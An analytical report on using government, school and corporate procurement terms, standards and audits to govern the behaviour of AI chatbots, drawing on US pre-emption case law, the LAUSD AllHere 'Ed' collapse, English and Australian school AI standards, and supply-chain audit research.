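In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the state kept a list of companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years, and refused to buy from them for three years, regardless of the quality of their products. Gould Inc. was on the list and sued. Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the state, because Congress had left it to a federal board to punish these violations and Wisconsin had added its own punishment.

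In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), by contrast, the Court unanimously upheld a public buyer's condition. A Massachusetts water authority was under a court order to clean up the harbour. Its project manager negotiated an agreement with construction unions that ruled out strikes for ten years, and the authority required every winning bidder to accept it. Contractors argued that federal labour law barred this requirement. The Court reasoned that a private developer could have insisted on the same agreement to finish on time, so a public owner could too. It distinguished *Gould* because Wisconsin had punished conduct unrelated to the company's work for the state.

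*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, now Myanmar. Such a company could still win some contracts, for example if no other bidder came within 10% of its price. Three months after the law passed, Congress adopted its own sanctions and gave the president power to tighten or lift them. All nine justices agreed that the federal law overrode the state's. The Court found that the state law penalised companies that Congress had chosen not to penalise and weakened the president's ability to bargain with Burma's rulers.

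Lower courts have turned these decisions into a two-question test, which a federal appeals court set out in *Cardinal Towing* (1999). The first question is whether the term serves the government's own interest in buying well, as a private buyer's term might. The second is whether the term is too narrow to be an attempt to set general policy. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, protects a term if the answer to either question is yes. In 2007 it let a California air-quality agency require state and local governments to buy cleaner vehicles for their own fleets, although federal law generally bars states and localities from setting emission standards for new vehicles.

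One part of Newsom's order closely resembles Wisconsin's list. It calls for recommendations on how to stop state bodies contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. If the court applied a state privacy law, excluding the company may not interfere with any federal scheme. If it applied a federal law whose penalties Congress meant to be complete, *Gould* would be a serious obstacle. California would have a stronger legal position if it excluded companies only for violations relevant to the contract work, such as misuse of medical data by a bidder for a patient records system.

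### Two clauses compared

Suppose California is buying a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for food assistance. It could write either of these illustrative clauses:

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Product clause | The chatbot supplied under this contract shall wrongly tell eligible people that they do not qualify in at most 1% of agreed test cases in English, and at most 1% in Spanish. |
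| Company-wide clause | The vendor shall not sell any customer an AI product that displays harmful bias. A vendor that does so may not bid for state contracts for three years. |

The product clause is much safer. Wrong answers create problems for the state directly, because eligible families go without food and staff have to handle the appeals. A private insurer would want similar accuracy from a chatbot that told customers about their cover. The clause also leaves the vendor free to sell a worse chatbot to other buyers. It passes both tests in *Cardinal Towing* and closely resembles the condition in *Boston Harbor*.

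The company-wide clause fails both tests. California gains nothing as a buyer if the vendor improves a hiring tool for a bank in Ohio, and the three-year ban works as a punishment, as it did in Wisconsin. Even so, a court might not find the clause pre-empted today, because the doctrine only matters when there is a federal rule that the state's term could conflict with. Wisconsin and Massachusetts each lost because a specific Act of Congress pre-empted their rules, but Congress has passed no general law on bias in AI products.

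A vendor could also argue that a state's purchasing rule burdens trade between states more than the Constitution allows. The Supreme Court has not extended a state's freedom as a buyer to markets where it isn't buying. But this argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states.

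The vendor could also invoke free speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require groups receiving money for HIV programmes to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition governed their speech outside the programmes. Courts have not settled whether to treat a chatbot's replies as the vendor's speech. If they do, California could specify replies in the chatbot it buys far more easily than in the vendor's other products.

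The planned certification could resemble either clause, depending on its final wording. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) contrasts the order with generally applicable legal obligations, but also describes it as an effort to "further regulate AI developers and deployers". Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* predicts that the terms will affect companies' AI policies nationally or globally. A challenger would quote the order's preamble, which promotes procurement as a tool "to shape market behavior", and Newsom's promise, in the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), to "use every tool we have" to make companies protect people's rights. The state could answer much of this by limiting the certification to products it buys and explaining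 how each requirement protects the people who use those products.

### What Washington, D.C. has done about state AI rules

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules. The ban exempted state laws that streamline procurement to help the adoption of AI, but this exemption might not have covered a law that added demands on vendors. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

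On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened those states' access to some federal broadband money. The president cannot override state law by executive order alone; that takes an Act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. So the order also told White House advisers to draft a law that would pre-empt conflicting state rules, but not lawful state rules on government procurement and use of AI. The White House framework of March 2026 would also preserve state procurement, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

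The exemption in the December order applies only to the proposed legislation. The task force could still sue over a purchasing rule, but it would have to base the suit on an existing federal law. The word "procurement" also leaves unclear which terms Congress would exempt. Both of the hypothetical California clauses would appear in procurement contracts, but a court could decide that the company-wide one regulates the vendor and that the exemption does not cover it.

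No general pre-emption law appears to have followed. In his September order, Newsom still complained of "inaction by Congress". In November California proposed mandatory safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals would regulate developers whether or not they sell to the state, so California could not rely on the market participant doctrine to defend them. If Congress passes a law that overrides state AI regulation but spares procurement, purchasing terms may become states' main remaining way to influence how AI products behave.

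### Can one model satisfy both governments?

Vendors that sell to California and to federal agencies may worry that the two will demand incompatible behaviour from their products. The December order targets state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs", and Cleary Gottlieb notes that this could be read to include some anti-discrimination safeguards. Federal contracts require vendors to work towards accurate and objective answers, and individual agencies may add stricter terms on neutrality.

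A state housing agency that uses a chatbot to help tenants find flats might forbid it to recommend neighbourhoods by their ethnic make-up, because steering tenants this way can be illegal discrimination. A federal statistics agency might want a chatbot built on the same model to give the ethnic make-up of any neighbourhood on request. The vendor can meet both requirements with separate system prompts, without making the state chatbot say anything false or the federal one recommend flats.

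Vendors can use separate configurations to meet different governments' requirements because most of the differences concern the task, which a vendor can set without retraining the model. Separate configurations make testing more expensive, and they cannot satisfy two governments that make conflicting demands about how the model is trained. CGP, a coalition of federal contractors, says in its *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that most contractors only integrate or use an LLM and generally cannot guarantee its neutrality.

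A clause that covers only the product being bought lets a state and the federal government each decide how its own chatbot behaves, and the vendor can keep both contracts. A company-wide clause would prevent this. If California required a vendor to promise that none of its products gave certain answers, the vendor's federal chatbot could breach the California contract even though no California agency used it. The vendor would then have to change the federal version or give up one of the customers.

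## School networks and shared product standards

California has a technology department that can write terms for AI products and advise on risky purchases, but few schools have anyone to do that. School networks have tried to share the work, either by publishing one set of standards for every vendor or by assessing each product once on behalf of many schools.

### How AI reaches classrooms

American public schools mostly buy through their districts, which vary widely. Los Angeles Unified, with about 400,000 students, signed a $6.2 million contract for a single chatbot. Bend-La Pine Schools in Oregon pays MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, about $64,000 a year, or $4 per student (Baires, 2026, *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot*). Oregon issues guidance on generative AI but leaves policy to the districts and does not track which tools they adopt.

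Other authorities do part of the checking centrally. The Department of Education in Victoria, Australia, requires schools to look for a shared risk report before they buy software or renew a licence. Australia's Catholic and independent schools are represented in the working group behind those reports. Elsewhere, a Catholic school may buy through its diocese or on its own. The shared reports cover security, privacy and online safety, so a Catholic network that wants a tutoring product to present Church teaching accurately has to add that requirement itself.

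Teachers also adopt free tools by clicking through the vendor's terms, which the district has not negotiated. Usually the district can only block the tool, as Bend does with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on student iPads. Vendors can also add AI to software that a school already has. Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026) records a parliamentary question about whether the British government was making sure that schools and parents knew of, and consented to, AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace. In reply, the minister cited England's product safety standards.

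### What England asks of products

The Department for Education's standards in *Generative AI* are written mainly for vendors, though schools can use them to choose products. The department first published them in January 2025. The current version, dated 19 January 2026, added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies (2026) traces many of the additions to a consultation with students in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, and suspects that many tools schools are using or trying out don't yet comply with the standards.

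Products for pupils must block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages, in images and when pupils misspell words. They must record prompts and replies, and alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or discloses something that suggests a risk to their safety. Before activating the product, the vendor must collect contact details for the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection.

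A tutoring product should not give final answers or full solutions by default. It should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a first step, and show the whole solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do the work for them.

The rules on emotional dependence are unusually concrete. Products should avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", except in short role plays that serve a lesson. They should not tell a pupil "You can trust me", invite personal disclosures or keep asking questions to prolong a session. They should have time limits that pupils can't bypass, although a teacher can override a limit and record the reason. The section on manipulation, which also covers teachers' tools, includes flattery, guilt, false confidence and pressure to conform.

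If a pupil seems distressed, the product should direct them to human help and may have to alert the safeguarding lead. It should detect signs such as mentions of self-harm, sudden increases in use at night and repeated refusals to end a session.

A reviewer can check some of this in minutes by searching transcripts for "I think". It is harder to check whether an attempt is "genuine", since a pupil who types "7?" may have worked out the answer or guessed. A contract could define an attempt as any step that uses information from the question, and then require the product to withhold the solution in, say, 95 of 100 test conversations where the pupil only types "just tell me".

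Distress alerts also need a maximum error rate. If 1,000 pupils each held five sessions a week and the product wrongly flagged one session in 200, the safeguarding lead would receive 25 false alarms a week and might start to ignore the alerts. The department wants reports that don't overburden staff, but it sets no error rate.

Vendors are responsible for checking their own products. The department accepts that some standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, but it makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assurance, even if that supplier built its application on a model it did not train. Teachmate, which sells AI tools for teachers, has published a section-by-section declaration of compliance, but this gives schools only the vendor's own account.

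The standards are guidance, so a vendor does not break the law merely by giving its chatbot a name. Some of them overlap with binding law, such as the Online Safety Act and data protection rules. A school or academy trust can make the rest binding by copying the passages it wants into the contract and stating the date of the version used. It may first need to settle what those passages mean. The department is working with the University of Oxford on a set of examples, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to illustrate the standards with imagined products and conversations.

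### The Australian and New Zealand assessment

Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S), run by a company that Australia's education ministers own, Education Services Australia, assesses products for schools in Australia and New Zealand. A vendor can start with a short online readiness check. It then asks a working group of privacy and security experts from the school authorities to prioritise its product. If the group selects the product, the vendor completes a longer questionnaire and supplies supporting documents, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Education. The vendor then sees a draft report that provisionally rates the product as low, medium or high risk, or non-compliant, and can clarify the findings before schools receive the final version.

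The New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S)* calls this a self-assessment. Reviewers rate the vendor's answers against set criteria, so the result depends heavily on what the vendor reports and can document.

Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S) added a module on AI in June 2024. The next version requires vendors to keep users' data out of training by default and to appoint an AI ethics lead who is independent of the development team and handles complaints (Safer Technologies 4 Schools, 2025). Vendors must also test whether users can get around the product's safeguards, whether personal information reaches the model and whether the product generates inappropriate content. ST4S's *Pilot of the New AI Module for the ST4S Framework* adds that young people must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI. ST4S has since introduced a separate Responsible AI Standard.

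Some products can't get an assessment at all. As of April 2025, Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Excluded / High Risk List* ruled out general chatbots not designed for schools, AI that makes decisions about enrolment or discipline, AI designed to process personal information, and services that analyse students' emotions or handle data on their mental health. A tutoring product that meets the English standard on detecting distress might therefore be ineligible in Australia. English officials were worried that a chatbot would miss a child in crisis, while the Australian list treats monitoring students for signs of crisis as a risk in itself. A vendor that sells in both countries may need two configurations.

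A poor result makes sales harder but doesn't necessarily prevent them. The vendor can't display the ST4S badge, which Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Product Badge Program* reserves for products rated low risk, medium risk or "Use Responsibly". Victorian schools must read the report's summary before buying, and must carry out any recommended actions that apply to them. Parents are less likely to learn of the rating, because New Zealand's ministry shares the reports with school staff in confidence.

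### The American data agreement

Many US districts use the National Data Privacy Agreement, a standard contract that the Student Data Privacy Consortium first issued in 2020. The vendor promises to use student data only to provide the service, to report breaches, and not to sell the data or use it for targeted advertising. The district can audit the vendor's security and privacy measures. A vendor can sign a general offer, which lets other districts in the state adopt the same terms without negotiating.

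None of those terms concerns what a product says to a pupil. A tutor that wrote every pupil's essays could comply perfectly.

| | English standards | ST4S | US data agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Government guidance | Rating of a vendor's answers and documents | Contract |
| Share that concerns behaviour | About six of 11 sections | A small part, mainly safety tests and disclosure that the product is an AI | None |
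| Who checks | The vendor | Reviewers for the school authorities | The district, through audits of data practices |
| If the product falls short | No penalty, unless a law or contract also applies | A worse rating and possibly no badge | Breach of contract |

The English standards are the most useful on behaviour but the least binding. An American district could attach the English rules on answers and emotional dependence to its data agreement and ask the vendor to include them in the general offer. If the vendor agrees, smaller districts in the state could adopt them by signing one page.

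### Los Angeles and the chatbot "Ed"

Los Angeles Unified had competitive bidding, data security rules and an inspector general when it bought a chatbot called Ed. The vendor, AllHere, beat two other bidders in 2023. It was a Boston startup known for automated text messages about school attendance and had little experience with AI. According to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*, the district and AllHere planned to market the product to other districts and share the profits. The district therefore had a financial interest in favourable findings about a product it was supposed to check.

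Ed was meant to answer students' and parents' questions about grades and upcoming tests, in many languages, and to help improve attendance and academic results. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told a conference that Ed was "going to fall in love with you", which is close to what the English standards now forbid.

AllHere's low price should have raised concerns. To work as promised, Ed had to combine records from many separate school systems. An expert quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) guessed that this could cost ten times what AllHere was being paid, and saw no evidence that the company had done such work before.

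Carvalho launched the chatbot Ed on 20 March 2024 and said that 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) reports that later accounts described a launch at a small number of schools, with a sample of students and parents at each. According to PACE, a California education research centre, the district would not say how Ed performed or how many people had used it.

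#### The warnings and the collapse

Chris Whiteley, a senior engineering director whom AllHere laid off that April, warned the district, its inspector general and state officials that Ed was mishandling student data. In *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024), Whiteley said that none of them replied. He also said that the software attached students' personal information to every prompt, even when it was irrelevant, and sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad. When a user typed "Hello", Ed replied with the student's grades and progress towards graduation.

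The contract required AllHere to follow the district's security policies, and the district said AllHere could not store student data abroad without its written consent. If Whiteley is right, the company breached terms the district had already written. He told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that he knew of no leak of personal information.

By mid-June 2024 AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched Ed off soon afterwards. The company filed for bankruptcy in September. Los Angeles had paid about $3 million and maintains it received the services it paid for. Carvalho promised a task force that would report in about three months, but 19 months later it had published nothing.

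#### The legal proceedings

In November 2024 federal agents arrested AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, on charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that she told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and that she falsely named New York City's and Atlanta's school systems as customers. She pleaded not guilty that December. The two sides had three conferences postponed in 2025 while they discussed a possible resolution, and Keierleber and Moore found no court activity between September 2025 and March 2026.

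The FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters on 25 February 2026. It also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant and longtime associate of Carvalho. Kerr helped AllHere win the contract and claims the company owes her $630,000. *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (AP, 2026) reports that the investigation appears to concern the AllHere deal, though the authorities have not confirmed this. Carvalho resigned on 21 June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reviewed the case that week.

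#### The checks that would have worked

Los Angeles would probably not have gone ahead with the purchase if it had called AllHere's past customers and checked independently audited accounts. If AllHere gave the district the customer list that it allegedly gave investors, two phone calls would have shown that it was false. The district would have needed to get the accounts directly from the auditor, because prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin set up a fake email account in a financial consultant's name to send false figures. A senior district official later defended the choice by pointing to AllHere's favourable press coverage.

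Neither check would have revealed how Ed handled data. To find that out, somebody at the district needed to log in to a test account, type "Hello" and read the reply. The excessive disclosure would have been obvious, and the district could then have requested the server logs to see where the data went. These checks take an afternoon, and the district could have made them a condition of launch.

Under its exclusion list, ST4S would have refused to assess Ed because Ed was designed to process personal information. But the ST4S questionnaire covers a product's security, privacy and safety, so it would have been unlikely to reveal that the vendor was running out of money.

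### Districts that switched AI off

Los Angeles has since adopted a moratorium on student use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year, according to Blume's *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026). Eng reports in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (2026) that Chicago dropped a plan to give high school students Google's Gemini this year but kept an AI-assisted literacy tool for younger children. In July, a rural New York district paused its plan for a humanoid robot teacher after a backlash, according to ABC News' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026).

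*Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reports that the Chicago school district's chief information officer told a school board committee on 3 December that the district would filter AI summaries out of Google Search and was talking to other search companies. Los Angeles has already blocked the summaries. Filtering works here because the summary is a separate part of the page. A network filter can't make an AI tutor give hints instead of answers, so a district would have to get that change from the vendor.

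In Bend, the vendor, MagicSchool, acted first. Its student chatbot, Raina, was a rainbow-haired character in a unicorn beanie, and the company's promotional videos called it a "new best friend". MagicSchool withdrew the character from students on 28 January 2026, nine days after England advised against such characters, and said that concerns about unhealthy relationships with chatbots were valid. Students could still use a version with no personality and a neutral voice.

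In February, the district's IT director was still defending Raina to a reporter two weeks after MagicSchool had removed it. MagicSchool had announced the change in a newsletter. The change was an improvement by the parents' standards, but a vendor could announce a worse one the same way, and the district might again find out late. A contract should require the vendor to notify a named person and receive that person's reply before a change takes effect.

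These districts cancelled, paused or blocked the product, or the vendor changed it. None is known to have rewritten a contract to specify how a product must behave. Public pressure is part of the reason, since parents tend to ask for a product's removal and a school board can vote on that in one evening.

### Who could do the checking

There is little direct evidence on how many districts can vet an AI product's behaviour. RAND found that about half of US districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2024, but a teacher who can use a chatbot may not know how to measure its error rate. Bend has an IT director, a group that advises on technology policy, and rules that let teachers decide what suits their students. It still missed the withdrawal of a prominent product, and one school board member said the advisory group needed more expertise. Los Angeles has far more staff, but it did not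 answer an engineer who described the fault.

Outside groups have begun to help school communities vet AI products. The Parabola Center, for example, published a sample policy for this purpose in November, according to *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools* (Wintersmith and Rath, 2026). A district can find the right questions in such a policy, but someone still has to run the product and judge its replies.

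Districts can save money by sharing the cost of testing. If a proper behavioural test cost $100,000 a year (an illustrative figure), Bend would pay more to test MagicSchool than to use it, but a hundred districts could share the test for $1,000 each. Education Services Australia says that vendors in ST4S also report lower compliance costs, because they no longer complete a separate assessment for each authority. Pooling may also give schools bargaining power that a single district lacks.

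ST4S is currently a weak check on behaviour, though. A vendor can answer a questionnaire honestly and still be wrong about its own chatbot, particularly if another company trained the model. Assessments can also be out of date. In January 2025 the program still accepted its 2023 framework, and products assessed under any version since 2020 can get a badge, but the AI questions were only added in 2024. Unless the older assessments have lapsed, a school can't tell from a badge whether a product's assessment included questions about AI. If the shared reviewers misjudge a product, they mislead every school that relies on them.

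Schools should keep the pool and use its questionnaire for facts that stay the same for a year, such as who owns the company and where it stores data. To check behaviour, the pool should hold accounts on the live products and run a few hundred secret test conversations every month, with extra runs whenever a vendor announces a new model. With this testing, the pool would have found out that Raina was gone at the next run. Teachers could write the conversations from real lessons, and the pool could alert member schools when the results change.

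## Supplier codes of conduct and terms passed down the supply chain

Schools have only recently begun to share standards for AI products, but clothing and electronics companies have set standards for their suppliers for decades, mostly on working conditions. They usually do this through a supplier code of conduct, which is a buyer's list of rules for its suppliers. Researchers have measured how well these standards work. Some buyers now add rules about AI to their codes, or publish separate AI standards that work the same way.

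### From a code to lost business

A code of conduct binds a supplier only if the supplier agrees to it, usually through a contract clause or a signed form. British Columbia's Provincial Health Services Authority introduced a code in May 2025 and requires every supplier, whatever its size or location, to complete a declaration. Codes can also reach companies that the buyer never deals with, but their effect on those companies depends heavily on the wording. The UK Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) expects suppliers to "encourage" their own supply chains to follow its code, and a supplier could meet that expectation by sending them an email.

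The Responsible Business Alliance's code (2024) is stricter. Electronics manufacturers wrote the first version in 2004, and companies in many other industries now use the code. A company that adopts it must require its direct suppliers to "acknowledge and implement" it too. The chipmaker AMD's supplier code imposes the same duty in nearly the same words.

Suppliers then assess themselves. Intel's *SPARC Code Conformance Requirements*, for example, includes the Responsible Business Alliance's questionnaires on facilities and labour practices. An outside audit may follow. A full audit covers 33 criteria, according to the Alliance's *VAP Full Assessment*. A typical visit to one factory lasts two to five days and includes document checks, interviews and a site tour, according to *Responsible Business Alliance*, a page for customers of the audit firm LRQA.

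If the auditors find problems, the factory writes a plan to correct them. The Responsible Business Alliance's *RBA Risk Based Due Diligence Model* describes a "closure" audit that checks whether the plan worked and is compulsory for priority failings. The code sets no penalty, so a supplier that fails loses business only if its customers buy elsewhere. Some buyers warn suppliers of this explicitly. For example, the *Viz.ai Supplier Code of Conduct*, from a company that sells medical AI, says that non-compliance may end a supplier's contract.

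The current version of the Responsible Business Alliance's code, 8.0, does not mention AI, even though it took effect on 1 January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. The Alliance's *Code of Conduct* page says updates come every five years, but the last two came after three. Either interval is too long for rules about chatbots, whose developers may release several models in a year.

The code does give buyers one form of leverage, because it requires suppliers to have a management system that ensures compliance with "customer requirements" for their products. If a hospital's contract limited what a chatbot could say about drug doses, a vendor that had adopted the code would need a process for keeping to that limit. But the code's duty of self-evaluation covers only customer requirements about social and environmental responsibility, so the vendor could leave the limit on the chatbot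 out of its self-evaluation.

### What buyers ask of their suppliers' AI

The AI terms in supplier codes and standards fall into four groups. Disclosure terms require suppliers to report which AI systems they provide and what they are for. Data limits restrict what suppliers can do with the buyer's information, such as training a model on it. Certification terms require evidence that the supplier manages AI properly. Behavioural requirements are the rarest, and no supplier code is known to set a maximum error rate for a product's replies or include a test of them.

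Hospital codes tend to include little about AI. Trinity Health's does not mention it. But Trinity lets its organisations set stricter rules, so a single hospital could add a page on chatbots without waiting for the whole system to revise its code. The code of HCML, a British health company, requires suppliers that use AI to leave all clinical decisions to suitably qualified people. This clause establishes who is responsible, but a supplier could comply with it even if its software gave those people bad advice.

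*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American health insurance and care company UnitedHealth Group, comes closer to a behavioural requirement. It makes vendors responsible for "taking reasonable steps to validate the outputs are accurate, complete, and unbiased". A vendor could take those steps, discover that a tenth of its product's answers were wrong, and still argue that it had complied. The same sentence requires "human review prior to delivery", but doesn't make clear whether a person must check every output or approve the model once. Nobody can check every reply from a live chatbot before a patient sees it, so a chatbot vendor would presumably take it to mean approving the model once.

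Vendors must also test for bias and harmful outputs at least once a year "or following any material update". Read literally, "or" lets a vendor that tested in January skip the test when it changes models in March, though UnitedHealth probably meant "and".

Microsoft has the most developed system. Its supplier programme began with privacy and security, and added AI requirements on 23 September 2024, according to Schellman's *Microsoft's SSPA Program Update* (2025). It now covers companies that develop, configure or run AI systems for Microsoft.

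The March 2026 revision made the AI requirements less about the product. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports that Microsoft dropped duties to carry out red teaming before deployment, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and to identify groups of people whom the system might serve badly. Schellman, which carries out these assessments, describes the revision mainly as consolidation, and SC&H's *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* calls it a targeted update. The total fell only from 67 requirements to 63, and duties on risk assessment and monitoring remain. But a risk assessment can be completed on paper without anyone using the product, which red teaming requires.

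One of the two new requirements bars suppliers from using AI systems that count as a "Prohibited Practice" in their work for Microsoft. It restricts what a system may be used for, so a supplier whose permitted chatbot gives wrong answers does not breach it.

### Certificates and the people who issue them

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) lets AI suppliers prove compliance either by hiring an independent assessor to check them against Microsoft's AI requirements or by submitting an ISO 42001 certificate. UnitedHealth asks only for development "in alignment with" ISO 42001 and two other frameworks, and claiming alignment is much easier than earning a certificate.

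ISO 42001 is a December 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has a policy on AI, assigns responsibility for it, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own performance. An outside auditor confirms this and returns each year. The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may be wrong, so a company can be certified and still sell one that misses emergencies, provided it has a process for assessing and treating that risk.

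A certificate is still of some use to a buyer, because a vendor with no record of its own tests or incidents will struggle to keep any promise about its product's behaviour, and an ISO auditor should notice the missing records. The certificate makes sense as a condition for bidding, alongside a test of the product.

Microsoft enforces its requirements more firmly than most buyers do. Suppliers must attest to their compliance each year within 90 days of a request, and the programme's staff cannot extend the deadline. If a supplier misses it, its status turns "Red" and Microsoft's purchasing software automatically blocks new orders covered by the programme, so no manager has to decide whether to confront a useful supplier. According to Microsoft's *SSPA* page, new suppliers can't start work until they have completed the process.

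The weak point is the evidence Microsoft receives. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. It must fix every failing before the assessor's letter goes to Microsoft, and the letter must not mention any requirement that the supplier cannot meet. This gets problems fixed, but Microsoft cannot tell from the letter whether a supplier passed easily or had many faults until shortly before. Microsoft publishes a list of preferred assessors, but Schellman reports that suppliers no longer have to use one of them for the AI requirements.

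### What factory audits found

The labour research gives good reason to worry about that arrangement. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the audit team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

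Those comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the auditors from differences between the factories, since suppliers that pay for audits may differ from the rest. To deal with this problem, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, splitting several hundred industrial plants at random. Half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The others were randomly assigned auditors who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that some of their readings would be rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited later polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, its results don't isolate the effect of the fee.

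Even honest audits may not improve conditions. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, 2007) examined Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Nike, a target of campaigns against sweatshops, had invested heavily in monitoring. An early version of the paper reported that conditions had stayed the same or worsened at almost 80% of the suppliers. The paper concluded that monitoring alone achieved little, but worked better when Nike also helped factories schedule their work and raise quality.

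Later research supports part of that conclusion. Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2017), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, compared more than 300 Nike suppliers before and after some of them adopted a new way of organising production that Nike promoted. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in serious violations, mostly on wages and hours. Health and safety did not improve. Better scheduling can remove the need for illegal overtime without fixing physical hazards such as missing fire doors.

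Auditors also miss problems that their standard doesn't cover. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked two of the factories inside against a labour code, but the code did not cover the building's structure. In August 2012 a factory in Karachi received a certificate for its management of working conditions, and about three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people.

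#### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and two global unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. It differed from an ordinary code in several ways. The Accord's engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and did so twice. One brand settled in 2018 for $2.3 million.

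In the first five years, factories fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. This is a far better record than Nike's, but it measures repairs such as new fire doors, which an engineer can confirm, rather than overtime, which a manager can hide by keeping a second set of time sheets.

It is also unclear how much binding arbitration contributed to the repairs. A rival group of mostly North American brands, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, did not let unions take brands to arbitration, and it reported that its factories had completed 93% of repairs by the end of 2018. Both groups used specialist inspectors, published results and stopped buying from factories that refused to cooperate. Those shared practices are the more likely explanation for the repairs, although the threat of arbitration may have kept some brands from leaving when costs rose.

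#### Does it help to be the biggest customer?

*Production Goes Global, Compliance Stays Local* (Distelhorst, Locke, Pal and colleagues, 2015) examined factories that supplied the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, combining audit results with visits and interviews in seven countries. A factory's country predicted its compliance, but repeated audits, training and the buyer's power over the factory did not. The result for buyer power contradicts many buyers' assumption that a code works best where one of them takes much of a supplier's output, because that supplier has the most to lose. Factories in China complied much less than those in countries with stronger regulators and civil society.

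This counts against the simple version of the claim, but Hewlett-Packard may have had power it did not use, since a customer that depends on a factory will hesitate to leave it. The Accord's factories often sold to several brands, and all the brands had promised to stop buying from any factory that refused repairs, so none of them had to be a factory's biggest customer. The evidence fits the narrower claim that suppliers respond when buyers can see a failure and will act on it together.

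Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of AI vendors. A hospital that provides much of a vendor's revenue can probably get a behavioural requirement into the contract more easily. But the factory research suggests that being a large customer will not make the product comply, so the hospital still has to find the failures.

### Where software differs from factories

Failures should be easier to find in software than in factories. Each factory has its own managers, building and local inspectors, so auditors in Dhaka learn little about a plant in Hanoi. A vendor produces its software centrally, so if two hospitals use the same model with the same system prompt, filters and documents, a fault that one finds is very likely to affect the other, and the vendor can quickly correct it for both.

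Testers also don't need to travel or make an appointment. A script can put thousands of questions to a chatbot through an ordinary account in the time an auditor takes to tour one factory. The vendor can't hide evidence by sending some workers home for the day, as a factory can, but it could configure a known test account to behave better than the accounts patients use.

Central production also has a disadvantage. A vendor can replace a chatbot's model overnight and make last week's test results useless for every customer, whereas a factory building changes little in the month after an inspection.

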